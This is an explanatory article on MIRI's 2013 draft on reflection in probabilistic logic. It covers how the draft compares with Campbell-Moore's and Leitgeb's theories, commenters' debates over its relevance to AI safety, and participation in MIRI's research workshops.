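Logicians call a theory of probability type-free if its probability symbol can apply to sentences that contain that symbol. The alternative is a hierarchy like Tarski's, with a separate symbol at each level for the probabilities of sentences at the level below. Catrin Campbell-Moore's work on self-referential probability, which cites the draft, belongs to the type-free literature but takes a different approach from the draft.

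Her approach adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which sentences like the liar never receive a truth value. It begins with a collection of possible worlds, each with its own degrees of belief, given as probabilities over the worlds in the collection. At first no statement about the probability symbol is settled at any world. The statement "φ has probability at least r" becomes true at a world once the worlds where φ is already settled as true have a total probability of at least r. It becomes false once the worlds where φ is already settled as false have a total probability above 1 − r. Repeating this settles more sentences and never unsettles any, so eventually another round changes nothing.

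The sentence "my probability is not at least 1/2" can be settled in one world only after it has been settled in another, so it stays unsettled in every world. The theory therefore gives only a range for its probability, from 0 to 1. The draft gives it a probability of exactly 1/2, by the argument that fixes P(W) at 0.3.

The draft gives every sentence a single probability and keeps the ordinary laws of probability, but it has to assign probability to nonstandard models. Campbell-Moore can keep the standard natural numbers, but has to accept that some sentences have no definite probability, only a range. Her method is therefore related to the one that the draft's introduction rejected for leaving too much undefined, although a narrow range is more informative than "undefined".

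The draft and Campbell-Moore also treat self-knowledge differently. The draft still requires the system to be certain of its own probabilities, but only to within an infinitesimal error. Campbell-Moore keeps exact statements and adds a truth predicate to the requirement. If it is *true* that φ has probability at least r, then that statement must have probability 1, and the same holds for the statement that φ does not have probability at least r. For the sentence "my probability is not at least 1/2", neither statement is settled as true, so the requirement doesn't apply and no contradiction follows. The draft's version is easier to use for someone designing an AI that must act on its beliefs, because decisions by expected value need numerical probabilities. A philosopher describing what a rational person should believe has less need for them, and may find infinitesimal errors harder to accept.

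Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb start from axioms rather than a model. They compare two basic systems, one in which probabilities add up over finitely many alternatives and one in which they also add up over infinitely many, and argue that the first is the better background for testing disputed principles.

They found that their basic theory is inconsistent with the axiom that if a sentence has probability 1, the statement that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. This axiom fails in the draft too. There, the sentence G that is equivalent to P('G') < 1 has probability 1, but the statement P('G') = 1 has probability 0.

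## What the result did for MIRI's standing and its workshops

Some LessWrong readers treated the draft as evidence about MIRI itself. In the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Kaj Sotala wrote that the result, and the interest Baez and Gowers seemed to be taking in it, had considerably raised his confidence that the people at MIRI could produce original and solid mathematics, and that such results would attract more talented mathematicians, who would produce more of them. His confidence that MIRI would succeed in its mission was "still pretty low", but much higher than a few days before.

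The commenter V_V had never thought MIRI would deliver anything scientifically noteworthy, and was impressed by the draft. Another commenter, private_messaging, was surprised to be praising the mathematics at all, and added that it was outside their expertise and that they didn't know whether it was new.

These are a handful of comments in a thread of 168, and none of the three commenters had checked the proof. Sotala relied partly on Baez and Gowers. The praise was more for the mathematics than for its use. In the same comment, private_messaging said an AI poorly designed for self-improvement is a lot less scary, which suggests that success in this research could make matters worse. Someone replied that the work's relevance to AI safety wasn't obvious.

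### The dispute over relevance

When MIRI (2013) announced the draft, it sent readers to Yudkowsky's post to learn how the result related to its mission. Much of the argument about that took place in the post's comments.

A user called smoofra liked the mathematics but thought MIRI was "barking up the wrong tree" in applying it to AI. Smoofra argued that standard set theory is far stronger than physics or practical decisions require, so an AI could do without some mathematical strength. The reply was that the loss repeats with each successor, which is a problem even for an AI that needs only ordinary arithmetic.

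The second objection was that the real danger lies in writing down the wrong goal, not in making invalid deductions. Yudkowsky answered that both are huge difficulties, but that most of the work in Friendly AI is probably in the AI part. Christiano argued more generally that people may learn to build a kind of system before they understand it, and then not quite get what they wanted. He saw a formal account of such systems as one way to reduce that risk, although he thought the risk was smaller than Yudkowsky did. Someone then asked whether the hard part of building an AI is finding the right deductions, rather than formalising and verifying them. Nobody in the thread answered, and the draft doesn't address that point.

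Kawoomba, another commenter, asked why anyone needed to solve the Löbian obstacle in advance. Kawoomba argued that an AI with a sensible goal would put off rewriting itself until it had worked out how to do so safely, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him more powerful if it might also change his goals. On this view, researchers should concentrate on the goal.

One reply was that actions that might change an agent's goals are hard to separate from ordinary ones. Gandhi would refuse the pill, but it is less clear whether he should eat eggs, since the body can turn their cholesterol into testosterone, which can affect aggression. Christiano thought that nobody would build an AI as cautious as Kawoomba's because it would never do anything productive. People would build something else, possibly a system that they understood less well and knew to behave well only from observation. Another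 commenter pointed out that an AI built with too little trust in its own mathematics might learn how to avoid losing more trust, but would not necessarily gain the trust it had lacked from the start.

Richard Loosemore, who had published on AI and complex systems, made the broadest objection. He said the argument mattered only if an AI's intelligence depended on the strength of its proof system, and he expected most AIs capable of human-level intelligence to be complex systems that did not depend on one. He therefore considered the work's importance vanishingly small.

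Christiano agreed that the work applied only to systems that rely on formal logic, but thought nobody understood advanced AI well enough to be so confident. He saw two alternatives to first-order logic, the standard formal logic used in the draft. Researchers could make major advances that mathematicians did not expect, or they could build systems whose reasoning they understood only empirically, as with human brains. Loosemore turned out to be right about the kind of AI people would build. Today's leading systems are trained neural networks, and researchers learn how they reason mostly by observing and testing them. This is Christiano's second alternative, though he had argued for building things one understands.

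Christiano also said that proof strength was not the main issue. He wanted a formalism in which a system could think "everything I think is pretty likely to be true". A thought experiment elsewhere in the thread shows why this might matter in practice, since an AI that distrusts itself could have a reason to rewrite itself. In it, a machine always acts on the judgments of a box called O, and O outputs "don't trust O". The machine still follows O, because it is built to, but it now expects to do badly. It therefore tries to replace itself with a machine run by a different box that O rates more highly.

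### The workshops in numbers

MIRI's list of its research workshops gives the dates, participants and affiliations for the series that began in November 2012. Comparing the names shows how many people at each workshop were new to the series.

| Workshop | Date | Place | Participants | New to the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | November 2012 | Berkeley | 4 | 4 |
| 2nd | April 2013 | Berkeley | 12 | 8 |
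| 3rd | July 2013 | Berkeley | 8 | 3 |
| 4th | September 2013 | Berkeley | 11 | 8 |
| 5th | November 2013 | Oxford | 11 | 6 |
| 6th | December 2013 | Berkeley | 13 | 6 |
| 7th | May 2014 | Berkeley | 9 | 0 |

The workshop series grew from four people to 35 within about a year. The newcomers included researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, Princeton, MIT and LMU Munich, some of whom already knew MIRI or its work.

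The draft can't explain the largest jump, because MIRI named all eight newcomers to the April workshop on 7 March, two weeks before the draft appeared. In the same post, MIRI said it was tentatively planning more workshops for the summer and autumn. The result itself may still have played a part, because MIRI had known about it since November and could have described it to the people it invited.

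The later workshops also moved away from the draft's question. In July the participants worked on the Löbian obstacle and on Abram Demski's earlier work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Their main result was about systems that learn from examples, checking a claim such as "every number has this property" case by case and, if the claim is true, becoming ever more certain of it. The participants proved that a system built to do this can end up giving probability zero to true statements of a more complex form, "for every number there is another number such that …". The September workshop was about decision theory.

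### The December 2013 workshop

John Baez, the best-known outsider, came to the sixth workshop, held from 14 to 20 December. MIRI (2013) had announced the workshop on 24 July and listed the Harvard logician Nate Ackerman among those already confirmed, so Christiano's talk at Harvard in October cannot be why Ackerman joined.

Results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts. In *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, Benya Fallenstein explained that participants had tried to write up the December results during the workshop week and in the days just after. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists what they produced. Fallenstein wrote three of the seven reports, and two were by newcomers, Jeremy Hahn of Harvard and Nate Soares of Google.

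Baez publicised the workshop in two posts, though he wrote none of the reports. Fallenstein advised readers to start with Baez's blog post, which introduced the two main themes. *Logic, Probability, Reflection, and more* lists them as scientific induction in mathematics and Löb's theorem.

The first theme was which probability assignment a reasoner should start from. The draft left this open, proving only that a suitable assignment exists. If a property Q holds for exactly 90 per cent of the numbers up to 10^100, the probability that an arbitrary number in that range has Q should be 0.9, but Demski's proposal gives about 0.5 for some large numbers that have a short description.

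Hahn, who wrote the report on this problem, gave a small example in the comments on the December results. Let q be the statement that exactly one of a, b and c is true. A process decides by coin flip whether a is true, then whether q is true, and then chooses b and c to fit. Among the outcomes where q is true, a is true half the time, while b and c are each true a quarter of the time. By symmetry each should be true a third of the time, but the process settled a before q could affect it. Demski's proposal also tends to settle statements with short descriptions early.

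Another commenter objected that the report considered only a narrow subset of the theories that contribute to the probability, and that simpler patterns might outweigh them. Hahn had already apologised for anything "fishy" in the report because it was written in a rush. The new approach made results available within days, but with less checking than the draft received.

The second theme was the Löbian obstacle. One idea was an infinite sequence of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory trusts the next. A commenter thought this useless because the sequence collapses into a single theory. Fallenstein agreed that T₀ proves everything the later theories prove. If T₁ proves a statement, T₀ can prove that T₁ does so and, because it trusts T₁, can prove the statement too. But an agent that uses T₀ still needs the later theories, because it can approve a successor that uses T₁ but not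 one that uses T₀.

While he was at the workshop, Baez also wrote about Löb's theorem on Google+, where Timothy Gowers asked for even a hint of what it might have to do with AI. The question is better evidence of Gowers's interest than anything from March, although it is about Löb's theorem and not the draft. It also suggests that the link to AI was still not obvious to him.

Qiaochu Yuan, who had attended earlier workshops, answered with a toy model of the Löbian obstacle. If an AI could prove that a successor with the same mathematics proves only true things, by Löb's theorem it could already prove anything it would leave to the successor, so it is unclear why the AI needs a successor. A reader objected that being able to prove something is different from finding out what is worth proving, and that a successor could be better at the latter. Someone replied that the toy model leaves out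 the search for what to prove.

### What drew people in

Yudkowsky had hoped that the result would interest mathematicians, and MIRI kept using it to present its work. MIRI's workshop list links to three discussions of the draft, and its fundraising appeal on LessWrong, "MIRI's 2013 Summer Matching Challenge", posted on 23 July 2013, linked to Yudkowsky's post. There is no evidence of how much money the draft helped to raise. The closest is a reader's comment, "Donated $300", under Fallenstein's December post, but that reader was responding to later work.

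Several people who discussed the draft in March later came to workshops. Demski attended in July and Gary Drescher in September, as did Nisan Stiennon, apparently the Nisan who supplied a reference for the fixed-point theorem. But Demski already had his own paper on probabilities for logical statements, which Christiano praised in the thread, and the July participants spent about a day going over that paper. Drescher's comment on the draft was about decision theory, which was also his workshop's subject. Catrin Campbell-Moore, who works on self-referential probability, came to Oxford in November, but it is unknown whether the draft led her to MIRI.

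None of these people is on record as having come because of the draft. The closest case is Nik Weaver, an outside mathematician who came because of a different MIRI paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. He attended the first day in December to give a tutorial on the paper he had written in response to it.

MIRIx, a series of workshops organised locally by people outside MIRI, provides better evidence of the draft's influence. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* is by someone who took notes on the draft in 2013 and hosted a MIRIx workshop in Seattle the following summer, where the discussion returned to it. The post's web address suggests that the writer is Quinn Maurmann, whom MIRI lists as a participant in a May 2015 workshop on logical uncertainty. If so, Maurmann studied the draft before attending MIRI's workshop, though this doesn't prove that one led to the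 other.

Other MIRIx groups had different interests. *MIRIxUW workshop report*, Sam Eisenstat's account of a four-person meeting at Waterloo in February 2015, discusses probability assignments that give too much certainty to statements the axioms leave open, and whether type theory could help. Eisenstat attended a MIRI workshop three months later.

MIRI's decision in 2013 to focus on mathematical research is a simpler explanation for most of the growth. It held five workshops that year and needed participants for each. The workshops also supplied MIRI with staff. By the end of 2017, its list gave MIRI as the affiliation of six people who had joined the series in 2013. Four of them, Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch, were among the eight named before the draft appeared. The other two were Demski and Soares. Soares probably wrote *Walkthrough of “Definability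 of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, so he had at least studied the draft closely.

### The later workshops

The growth stopped in 2014. MIRI (2014) announced that all the participants in its seventh workshop, on decision theory and on agents that approve successors like themselves, were veterans. It began to bring in new people again through six introductory workshops between May and August 2015. Two were on logical uncertainty, three on decision theory and one on Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself.

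The original series had two more workshops, in August and November 2016, and most participants had attended before. MIRI also held four workshops on machine learning between August 2016 and April 2017, covering problems that researchers could model in existing systems. By November 2017 Christiano was at OpenAI and his research had become a separate programme. MIRI held a weekend that month on how its research related to his.
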